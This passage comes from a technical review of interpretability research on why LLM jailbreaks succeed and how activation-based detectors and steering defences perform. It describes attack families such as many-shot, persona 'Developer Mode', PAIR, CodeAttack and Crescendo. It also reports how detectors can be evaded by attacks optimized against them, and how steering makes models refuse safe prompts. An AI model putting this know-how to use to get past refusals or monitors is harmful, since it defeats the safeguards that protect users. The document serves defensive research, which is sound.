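The classifiers did much worse on methods they weren't trained on. Kirch and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each method had been left out once. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and in many cases the classifier did worse than guessing. Ministral was the only model where accuracy was consistently higher. Nonlinear classifiers had the same problem as linear ones.

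Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. They add that a universal feature might exist that their classifiers can't detect.

### What a failure to transfer can mean

A classifier can predict whether an attack will succeed without detecting why attacks succeed. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 10%. A classifier that only recognises the method will be right 90% of the time, but it will have no basis for predicting whether a third method will work. Kirch and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures overall, but not necessarily within each method.

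Other classifiers have learned shortcuts of this kind. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined one that was meant to detect harmful prompts from a model's early layers. A classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random example of one kind higher than a random example of the other. This classifier's AUROC was 0.643 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones but 0.866 for telling two collections of harmless prompts apart, so it was largely detecting topic. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data.

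A classifier can also have poor accuracy on a new attack even when its signal transfers. Suppose that successful attacks usually score about +1 and failed ones about −1, and the classifier predicts success for any score above zero. If the new attack's odd wording lowers every score by 3, successes will score about −2 and failures about −4. The classifier will then predict failure every time, although its scores still separate the two groups perfectly. AUROC, unlike accuracy, can distinguish this case from one with no shared signal.

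There is another reason to think the models may have shared a signal. If most successful attacks lead to an agreeable opening and most failed ones to an apology, then whatever the attack, that difference must be present in the final layers at the last prompt token, where the model computes its first word. Averaging over all layers may have blurred the difference. The grading may have blurred it too, because it was based on whether the whole answer was harmful, and a model can open agreeably and then write something useless.

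David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, show that results depend heavily on how researchers read the activations. They trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, whether or not the attack succeeded, and tested them on prompts from sources absent from the training data. In Gemma-4-12B, adding a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. The instruction aligned the directions that marked malicious prompts from different sources. In their broader tests on Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

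A model whose signals look scattered can produce a shared signal when asked for a classification. But classifying is an extra task, so a signal that appears only then may play no part in how the model ordinarily decides whether to answer.

Transfer is easier when attacks have an obvious feature in common. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page. *BASIS* (2026) trained classifiers on one of six types of injection at a time, and the classifiers ranked examples of the other types perfectly. All six types present data as a command, so they share a feature that a classifier can detect. Jailbreaks share a goal, but they don't necessarily have a feature like this in common.

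Kirch and colleagues also used their classifiers to steer the models, adjusting the activations at every token until the classifier predicted success or failure. With the best type of classifier, steering toward success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and steering toward failure reduced harmful answers about as much as a short round of safety training did. The classifiers had therefore detected something that influences compliance. Real attacks may not use it, though, because steering can change a model's behaviour through activations that no prompt would produce.

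### Explaining one success at a time

One can also set aside what jailbreaks have in common and ask why a particular one worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called LOCA. It starts from a plain request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers, and searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring the refusal back. It works as follows:

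1. Pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request to make the lengths match. The chat template is the same in both prompts, so its tokens pair up exactly.
2. Run both prompts and compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible first token of its answer. The difference *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the probabilities are identical.
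3. For every jailbreak token *i* and every SAE feature with direction *v*, estimate how *D* would change if the token's activation $h_i$ took on the value that its partner $h_i^{\text{plain}}$ has along *v*:

$$\Delta D \approx \left(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\right)\left((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i) \cdot v\right)$$

4. Make the one change that should reduce *D* the most, run the rest of the model again, and return to step 3.

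The first factor in the formula is how fast *D* changes as the activation moves along *v*, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. If *D* falls by 0.5 per unit and the patch moves the activation 2 units, *D* should fall by about 1. Re-estimating after each change matters because one patch can alter the effect of another. Two earlier methods, which chose all their changes at once and averaged over tokens, usually failed to restore refusal even with 20 changes.

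Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. They counted refusal as restored once the model's most likely first token was the same as for the plain request.

| Model | Layer where LOCA restored refusal reliably | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 7 of 32 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 10 of 26 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 of 62 and later | 9 |
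| Qwen3-8B | about 22 of 36 | 10 |

These numbers are very small compared with the number of activation values. One of the jailbreaks had more than 670 tokens, or about 2.7 million activation values in a single layer of Llama, and each change adjusts one token along one direction. A few changes were enough early in Llama, but only after the middle of Gemma 3 and Qwen, so the depth at which a few changes can explain a jailbreak depends on the model.

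However, a jailbreak that can be reversed by undoing a few changes may have made many more. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds 5, and that a jailbreak lowers the signal from 10 to 4.5 through a hundred changes of 0.055 each. Undoing any ten of them raises the signal to 5.05 and restores refusal. LOCA would report ten changes although the attack made a hundred. It might also report a different ten for the next prompt, even if both attacks worked in the same way.

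LOCA also has over 80 million possible changes to choose from for the 670-token jailbreak, one for each combination of a token and one of more than 125,000 SAE features. Pairing the jailbreak's tokens with random tokens from the plain request worked just as well, which is odd if the changes explain what happened at particular words. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar information about safety.

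The LOCA researchers expected explanations to differ between attacks and topics, but did not measure how often the same features recur. They did find that LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request in Llama's early layers, then shifted in the middle layers toward punctuation and the chat template, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act.

Even a single jailbreak can have several explanations. Kumar and Ahuja examined a prompt that told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode" and asked about obtaining illegal firearms. At layer 11, they restored refusal with two changes, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. This makes intuitive sense, since the prompt presented the request as a technical matter. At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, involving features for generic text, newsletters and chemical companies.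 The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely if the label is right. Kumar and Ahuja call their interpretations of early layers error-prone and mostly blame the SAEs.

Relying on the first token also causes some errors. In about 10% of the Llama pairs checked, the answers to the plain request and the jailbreak began with the same word, often "I", so LOCA had almost no difference to remove.

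### Gradual drift in three different senses

Several studies from 2026 describe jailbreaks as a drift between two regions of activation space, one typical of harmless prompts and the other of harmful ones. They track this drift across layers, across the examples in a long prompt, or across the words of the answer.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed prompts from layer to layer. At each layer, they ranked 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from the prompt under test, then averaged the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless prompt, the nearest harmless one ranks 31st, so a higher average means the tested prompt looks more like a harmful request. Harmless prompts kept low averages at every layer. Jailbreaks from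 AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts, looked most like harmful requests around layers 16 to 20 and moved closer to the harmless prompts after about layer 22.

The team used these ranks to build a detector, trained on harmless trajectories to flag unusual ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94 over ten attacks and four models. When the team optimized attacks against the detector, 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. Attacks tailored to each of four earlier detectors did both in an average of 60% of attempts on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. An attacker can't optimize ranks directly, so the team optimized distances instead. A better substitute might evade the detector more often.

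This result is only limited evidence of a common mechanism, because a detector that learns only from harmless prompts can catch ten attacks that are each abnormal in a different way. Zhang and colleagues stress that the pattern is irregular and not tied to particular layers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at successive layers also separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. But jailbreaks were associated with a downward trend in entropy in Llama and Qwen and an upward trend in Gemma, so a rule learned from one model family could fail completely on another.

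In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with harmful questions and compliant answers before asking the real question, and the model's activations drift as examples are added. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final question fixed and varied the number of examples. They plotted the activations at the last token on two axes chosen to capture the main differences among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay in the harmful region. With 2, 4 and 8, they moved steadily toward the harmless region, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The progression was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

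Crossing over did not guarantee compliance. Fewer than half of the many-shot attacks on Qwen succeeded, even with 32 or more examples. The two axes may miss other changes that matter. A test with equally long harmless examples would show how much of the drift comes from prompt length alone.

Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful data. If $g_i$ is the shift in activations that training on example *i* would cause, their approximation for the total shift from *N* examples is

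$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where η is an effective learning rate. This is an average. If every example pushes equally far in the same direction, the total is the same for 16 examples as for one, so the formula predicts a growing drift only if η grows with *N*. The derivation also assumes from the start that examples work like a training step. It is an interesting analogy, but the plots are better evidence than the mathematics.

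The analogy led to an effective defence. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal to the end of the prompt. On one collection of requests, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the example at the start of the prompt only reduced the rate to 58.0%, and placing it in the middle reduced it to 42.5%. They say the defence works by pulling the harmful question's activations back toward refusal. That can't be literally true, because the example comes after the question and, like an adversarial suffix, can only affect the tokens that follow it, where the answer begins.

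Drift during the answer runs in the opposite direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to locate the two regions in eight selected layers. For each new token of an answer, they calculated a risk score

$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each *d* is a distance from the centre of a region, adjusted for how widely that region spreads in each direction. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the score was often within the normal range for harmless text. It then rose as the model wrote. In Vicuna-7B it crossed the danger threshold almost immediately, while in Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens.

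Their detector pauses the answer when a smoothed version of the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, then prompts the model to judge whether the text so far is safe. In four models, it cut the average success rate of twelve attacks from 52–75% to 2–10%. It usually intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, but needed about 86 for an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction. Without the second check, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, so the drift alone is a fairly imprecise sign of danger. Liu and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works and optimize against it.

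| Study | What the drift follows | Where the activations come from | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | successive layers | last token of the prompt | harmful to harmless |
| Chen and colleagues | number of examples | last token of the prompt | harmful to harmless |
| Liu and colleagues | successive answer tokens | the answer | harmless to harmful |

These opposite findings are compatible because many jailbreaks make a request look harmless by the time the model starts to answer, but the activations look harmful again once the model is writing harmful text. The activations would probably look harmful at that stage however the attack had worked, since they reflect the text the model is producing. They are therefore useful for detecting jailbreaks during the answer, but of little use for learning how the attacks got past refusal.

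### Similar effects, different routes

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) give better evidence for a common effect. They computed a vector for each class of jailbreak from how that class shifts the model's activations. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Some of this similarity could arise just because jailbreak prompts tend to be longer and more elaborate than plain requests. But subtracting the vector for one class also made attacks from other classes less successful, even when the vector came from optimized gibberish suffixes. So at least part of what the classes share seems to affect whether the model complies.

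Different jailbreaks may work in the same way largely by suppressing some of the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected the SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that were most useful for resisting jailbreaks, and the top 25 were all weaker in the jailbreak than in the original request.

*HARC* found that different attacks can still suppress different signals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt that gave the model a persona lowered only the refusal signal. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both. During the first 32 tokens of the answer, both signals were strong again for the persona prompt and PAIR, and moderately active for CodeAttack.

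These routes look distinct at layer 27 of 32, but the same attacks would be harder to tell apart at layer 12, where the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide. The PAIR result is also puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began. Perhaps layer 27 is too late to affect the decision, or refusal depends on something besides the refusal direction.

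Attacks that supply an agreeable opening for the answer, like the one Deng and colleagues studied, work in yet another way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that they hardly affect the model's recognition of harm. A classifier gave harm readings of 0.91 to 0.98 on prompts where the attack succeeded, as high as on those the model refused. Copying activations from a refusal into the model raised the refusal rate to 74%, so the model could still refuse.

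Averaging over many attacks would hide these differences, but comparing only the prompts would exaggerate them, because very different prompts can weaken the same signal. The differences also affect what a monitor should check. A monitor that checks the prompt's activations for harm should catch an attack that supplies the opening words of the answer, but it could miss a request that PAIR has rewritten. Checking the answer could catch both, but only after the model has started writing.

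## Why do ablation and patching give conflicting answers?

Suppose three components each add 2 to a refusal score on a harmful request, for a total of 6, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3. Removing any one component leaves 4, so the model still refuses and each component looks unnecessary. Removing any two leaves 2, and the model no longer refuses. Reversing a single component, so that it subtracts 2, also leaves 2. An attack that reverses one component can therefore succeed even though removing that component would not stop the refusal.

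In this example, if an attack reverses A, copying A's normal activation into the attacked run raises the score from 2 to 6 and restores refusal. Patching therefore identifies A as the place where the attack acts, while ablating A on a plain harmful request suggests that A doesn't matter. Both results are correct because patching tests what the attack changed, and ablation tests whether the model can refuse without A.

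Real models show the same pattern. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that models still refused when safety-related attention heads were removed, but not when what those heads attend to was disrupted. Yin and colleagues similarly disabled refusal by pushing the outputs of eight heads against the refusal signal, which is closer to reversing those outputs than to removing them.

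*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts removal and reversal on a single scale. A component's dose λ is 1 in the unaltered model, 0 when its signal is removed and −1 when its signal is reversed. If we vary only A, the refusal score is 4 + 2λ and refusal fails once λ falls to −0.5, so an experimenter who only lowers λ to 0 won't see the failure.

### Components that make up for a loss

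B and C contribute the same amount whether or not A is there. In real models, later components often change their contributions after a removal and compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally suppress the model's top prediction, also suppressed it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together compensated for about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that directly adds 10 to a logit might therefore lower that logit by only 3.

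*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair after removing single attention heads in several model families. The repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so everything that remains is larger after normalization. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and removing it enlarges the rest by 2%, the logit falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

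Backup components can hide almost the entire effect of an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary", whose logit is 2.57 higher than that of "John". Removing all three changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

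To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head with and without the three main heads in place. They then ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was without the main heads. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best ranking based on the intact model reached only 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so these backups are specific to the heads they replace. Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the main components are intact. Even precise tests of one component at a time can therefore miss parts that keep a behaviour going.

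Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything needs to switch on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They varied the dose λ of these core neurons and measured the contribution *E* of each of 81 downstream units to the correct verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, most contributions followed a straight line:

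$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly it depends on them. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units and negative for 52 of those. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core neurons more as their signal gets stronger. Removing the core signal removes this opposition, which looks like repair.

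The two accounts may describe the same components. A unit with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the unaltered model and 2 once the core signal is gone. It would look dormant if it were removed alone, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a linear rule like this, all with negative slopes. But their main evidence comes from one task and one answer token, so refusal might behave differently.

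### Different neurons, the same refusal

Redundancy also helps explain why methods can disagree about which neurons produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) audited several methods for finding important neurons, treating each row of a weight matrix, which produces one output value, as a neuron. Two of the methods estimate how much each row contributes to an output, one by tracing contributions backwards through the layers and the other by adding up gradients along a path. The researchers used both to find rows that favoured compliance on harmful requests more than on matched harmless ones, then set the top-ranked rows to zero.

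Either set of rows could make a model refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests about hate and crime rose to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Yet in all four models tested, the top 1% of rows from the two methods had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.03 to 0.06. Two sets of 1,000 rows with that overlap would share about 60 to 110 rows.

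The choice of rows still mattered. For requests about crime, zeroing the rows from one method led to 92.6% refusal, compared with 26.4% for equally many random rows in the same layers. As Eswar and colleagues point out, the test shows that a set of rows is sufficient and specific, but not that it is necessary. It therefore didn't identify a unique set of rows responsible for refusal. Li and colleagues' safety regions should be interpreted with the same caution because they changed with the dataset.

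Part of the effect was a general reluctance to answer. The refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and math accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points in the hate and crime experiments. If many different changes can make a model overcautious, it is less surprising that two nearly separate sets of rows could do so.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

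In a related study on editing facts in models, Hase and colleagues found that the layers carrying a fact were not the best ones to edit. To check whether this was because overwriting a fact is a different task from locating it, they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model recall them from a prompt with a garbled subject. They had used the same kind of prompt to locate the facts. Even then, knowing where a fact was carried explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

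Later experiments mostly support them. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted synthetic facts into known sets of weights. A localization score identified the correct set with an AUROC of 0.981. But when they tried to make the model forget the facts, a fact's storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. LoRA weights were the better choice for 35 of the 36, including many facts stored elsewhere.

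How closely the layers that carry facts match the best layers to edit varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, found a correlation of 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another. The location of a single fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20 in differently phrased prompts.

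A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They selected the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a simple vector made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they optimized the edit separately for each set of heads, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were equally effective, though none of these was especially good at separating true answers from false ones. The first comparison had favoured the selected heads because the same statistics determined both which heads to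 choose and how to steer them.

Localization can still help to limit side effects. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) removed hazardous knowledge from three language models. It patched activations in both directions between hazardous questions and matched harmless ones, then scored each module (one weight matrix in an attention or MLP block) by the combined effect. The top 20% of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total, depending on the model. In Qwen3-8B, editing 1% of the weights lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of general performance. Editing 5% lowered accuracy slightly further, to 38.8%, but preserved only 91.8% of general performance. The paper describes the causal effect as concentrated but not strictly localized. Its score sums the results of a necessity test and a sufficiency test, so a module could rank highly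 by passing only one.

Testing a weak intervention first may be the best way to predict how a stronger one will change a model's behaviour. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) steered models on 3,000 test items at various layers and strengths. The response to weak steering predicted the effect of stronger steering well, while information about where a fact or reasoning step was represented added little to such predictions.

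### Circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on average, but an attacker looks for exceptions. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits matched the full model least closely. They ran each circuit on a million pairs of inputs. The first input was an ordinary example of the task, and the second supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence (higher is worse) between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

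| Circuit's task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Gong and colleagues looked for backups in the first circuit, which did worst on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The date circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

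Some of the divergence comes from the test itself. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit, the activations from outside the circuit came from the same second input and pushed the prediction toward a word in that input. None of these inputs was an attack, but a refusal circuit with similar gaps could look accurate on average while leaving out the components that a jailbreak uses.

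### Choices that tilt a result

In the three-component example, an experimenter's choices can make A look important or irrelevant:

| Choice | A looks important | A looks irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Question | are A and B together sufficient for refusal? | is A necessary for refusal? |
| Removal | A and B together | A alone |
| Outcome | the score, which falls by 2 without A | the refusal rate, which stays the same |
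| Strength | reversing A | setting A to zero |

Studying only successful attacks can also lead researchers to blame the wrong component. Suppose an attack always cancels A's contribution but doesn't affect B, which contributes 2 on most requests and only 0.5 on one in ten. The attack fails when B contributes 2, because the score is still 4, and succeeds when B contributes 0.5, because the score drops to 2.5. Someone who compared the successful attacks with typical refused requests would find B weaker every time and might conclude that the attack suppresses it. Comparing each attacked request with the same request without the attack would show that only A changed, and the failed attacks would show that cancelling A isn't enough.

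Interventions can also produce activations that no real input would. Setting a neuron to zero, for example, can reverse or amplify its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero pushes it far past the false statement's value, a dose of −4 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. On the false statement, the same ablation has a dose of +4, which makes the neuron's normal signal four times as strong. Using the neuron's average activation is better because it gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but the dose can still be large when the two activations in a pair are close together. Results from such extreme doses may be irrelevant to real attacks.

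### What a convincing test of localization would include

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes close to a full test, although it doesn't involve attacks. It examined how a language model updates an internal state in two algebraic tasks. In one task, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect under study, while cutting comparable links did not. Restoring the original link brought the effect back, and the result held on separate data. In the other task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but four links together accounted for 68.7%. The same kind of test could therefore distinguish a concentrated mechanism from a partly distributed one.

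A similar test of an adversarial vulnerability would include the following steps:

1. Test the components on reworded requests and on attacks that failed.
2. Restore the components' normal activations during an attack and check whether the failure disappears. Then copy their attacked activations into an ordinary run and check whether the failure appears.
3. Remove the components one at a time and together, then search the altered network again for backups.
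4. Take the random components from the same layers as the chosen ones, and optimize the interventions equally hard in both cases.
5. Vary the strength of each intervention within the range that real inputs produce. Measure the underlying score as well as the attack success rate.
6. Report the worst cases as well as the average.

If restoring A stopped every attack in the original set but new attacks succeeded through B, each attack would be localized even though the vulnerability as a whole was not. If the new attacks also failed and ordinary performance did not drop, that would be strong evidence that the vulnerability is localized.

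## Can ablating or steering features stop attacks?

A repair at one place in a network can stop an attack that acts in many places. Suppose a model gives harmful requests a refusal score of 8 and harmless requests a score of 2, and refuses anything that scores 5 or more. An attack lowers a harmful request's score by 4, through 400 components that each contribute 0.01, so the request scores 4 and the model complies. If a developer then adds 2 to the score by steering at a single late layer, the score rises to 6 and the model refuses, even if nobody knows which 400 components the attack uses. So here too, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the attack acts.

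Steering can raise the scores of harmful requests only so far, because it raises the scores of harmless requests too. Adding 3 would bring harmless requests to 5, and the model would refuse everything. If steering adds slightly less than 3, an attack has to lower the score by almost 6 instead of 3, but any attack that can do so still succeeds. Adding the same amount to every score is equivalent to lowering the threshold, so it can't widen the gap of 6 between harmful and harmless requests. Steering also does nothing against an attack that bypasses it, for example by lowering the score after the layer where the steering acts.

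Real scores vary, which leaves even less room. A harmless question such as "How can I kill a Python process?" might score 4, and adding 1 would make the model refuse it. A defence can do better only if it adds more to attacked requests than to harmless ones.

Steering can also change the score by accident. If a steering vector has length 4 and a cosine similarity of −0.25 with the refusal direction, adding it lowers the score by 1. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors made with a common method changed jailbreak success rates, and that the effect grew with model size. Removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced this effect but did not fully restore safety, so the vectors must have affected refusal in some other way too.

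### Holding one refusal feature high

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to strengthen refusal through a single SAE feature. The researchers recorded which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused one request for instructions to make a weapon. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers set candidates from this group to a high value and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. They then fixed that feature at 10 or 12 for every prompt.

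| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics | Success of a multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |

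At the higher setting, refusals rose by 62 percentage points on safe prompts but by only 38 on unsafe ones. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, works up to a harmful request over several messages. A written instruction to consider safety stopped it slightly more often than steering did and barely affected the knowledge and mathematics scores.

The threshold model explains the extra refusals but not the lower test scores. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a test question. It answered more questions wrongly, and on the multiple-choice knowledge test it chose option C far too often. Forcing a philosophy feature to a high value could lower the scores even more. Much of the drop in scores therefore seems to come from forcing any feature to a high value at every token, whether or not the feature is related to safety.

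### Restoring what a jailbreak suppresses

CC-Delta, the defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, uses a different rule to choose features. Instead of looking for features that are active during a refusal, it looks for those that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request:

1. Take a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak template. For each SAE feature, average its activation over the request's own tokens in both prompts, and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
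2. Discard features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the style of the templates. Test whether each remaining feature changes consistently in one direction.
3. Rank the features that pass by the size of their median change divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top *n*.

The defence then works at one middle layer. It encodes each activation with the SAE, shifts the selected features by their average change, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the shift cancels out, which leaves

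$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{f \in \text{selected}} \Delta_f\, w_f$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the average change in feature *f*, $w_f$ is the direction that the SAE assigns to it, and α is the steering strength. For fixed settings, the sum is the same for every token of every prompt. CC-Delta therefore amounts to adding one constant vector. Computing this vector in advance gave the same activations to within rounding error and avoided an SAE calculation that took 13 to 29 times as long.

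Good protection often required tens to hundreds of features, even though their combined change acts along one direction in one layer.

Ordinary steering also adds one constant vector, the average difference between two sets of activations, so the SAE only helps by picking a better direction. Suppose jailbreak templates change 1,000 features by 0.1 each, in directions at right angles to each other, and only 100 of these features affect refusal. The ordinary steering vector has a part of length 1 that affects refusal and a part of length 3 that doesn't. A vector built from only the 100 relevant features gives the same push toward refusal without the irrelevant part, which might damage the model's answers.

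The experiments support this account. On Llama-3.1-8B, CC-Delta's balance between safety and usefulness got worse without the comparison of matching tokens, even worse without the statistical test, and collapsed without both. Adding the token comparison to ordinary steering made that method ineffective, so comparing the right tokens is not enough. Few of the selected features are obviously related to harm, so although the selection finds a useful direction, it doesn't explain why the features in it matter. The top-ranked feature in Llama responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, and automatic descriptions link others to musicians and health-conscious drinks.

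The team chose the features using five jailbreak templates, then tested the defence on four models and thirteen attacks. The table covers the twelve attacks that use fixed templates or rewriting rules. Its safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Both steering methods use the strength that gives the most safety without lowering any of the three usefulness scores (general knowledge, instruction following and fluency) by more than 10 points.

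| Model | No defence | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Instruction following lost with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 9.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 9.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 points |

CC-Delta does moderately better than no defence. When there was no limit on how much usefulness a model could lose, CC-Delta raised safety scores to about 99 in every model, but fluency fell from nearly 100 to below 20. Much of that safety is worthless because it comes from text too unreadable to give harmful instructions.

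On the seven template and rewriting attacks not used to choose the features, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than ordinary steering in all four models. The difference was largest in Llama, where ordinary steering severely reduced usefulness. On familiar attacks, ordinary steering did better in Gemma-2-9B. The transfer to new attacks suggests that CC-Delta restores something that several jailbreaks suppress, which fits the evidence that different jailbreaks have partly the same effect.

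The thirteenth attack was PAIR, in which the attacking model can revise each prompt up to twenty times based on the target's answers. It lowered the undefended models' safety scores to 17–22. With the 10-point limit on lost usefulness, CC-Delta raised them only to 25–36. With a 25-point limit, the scores were 63–68 in three models but 34 in Gemma-2-9B. PAIR has no access to the steering vector, so it can't optimize its prompts against the vector directly.

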